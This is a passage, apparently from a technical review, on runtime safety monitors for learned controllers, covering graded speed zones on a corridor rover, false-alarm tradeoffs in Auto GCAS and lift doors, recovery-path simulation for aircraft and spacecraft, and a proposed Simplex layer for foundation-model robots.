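Nesti and colleagues use graded responses on a small rover that drives through a corridor. They have no Lyapunov function for this task, so the monitor measures distances to walls and obstacles. The rover's speed limit drops to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as it gets closer to them. In the innermost zone it stops until a human operator releases it. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the speed limits were enough, and the rover finished without stopping. The researchers kept the zones at the sides small because larger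 ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, and they accepted less protection against fast sideways approaches.

People may also respond to false alarms by disabling the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues would accept far more false alarms, because missing a person in the doorway is worse than making passengers take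 the stairs.

### Systems without a safe fallback

Stopping is a natural fallback for a ground robot, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a repeating motion instead, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The set of such motions is often small, so the trusted controller may need time to get there. The monitor can simulate this recovery in every cycle and accept the learned controller's next action only if two conditions hold from the state it leads to:

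- the recovery path avoids all unsafe states for T seconds, and
- it ends in the set of safe repeating motions.

If the next action fails this test, the system follows the last recovery path that passed. This method uses one simulation per cycle instead of a large region of attraction, which is hard to compute. A longer T covers more states, but small errors in the model grow along the path, as they did for the robot that needed a 15-cycle prediction.

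Some learned controllers perform tasks that no simple controller can finish. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large language and vision models, with a verified safe controller to take over. The proposal is part of a research agenda and has not been tested. For a robot arm that follows written instructions, the safe controller might only be able to stop or hold still, and even that can be unsafe if the arm is carrying something hot over a person.

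In other states, no recovery exists. A car heading for a wall 2 feet away at 100 miles per hour cannot avoid hitting it. The only protection is to keep the system out of such states, which again requires a threshold that triggers earlier. Auto GCAS has a related limit. If the aircraft is too slow for the pull-up, the system informs the pilot instead of attempting it.
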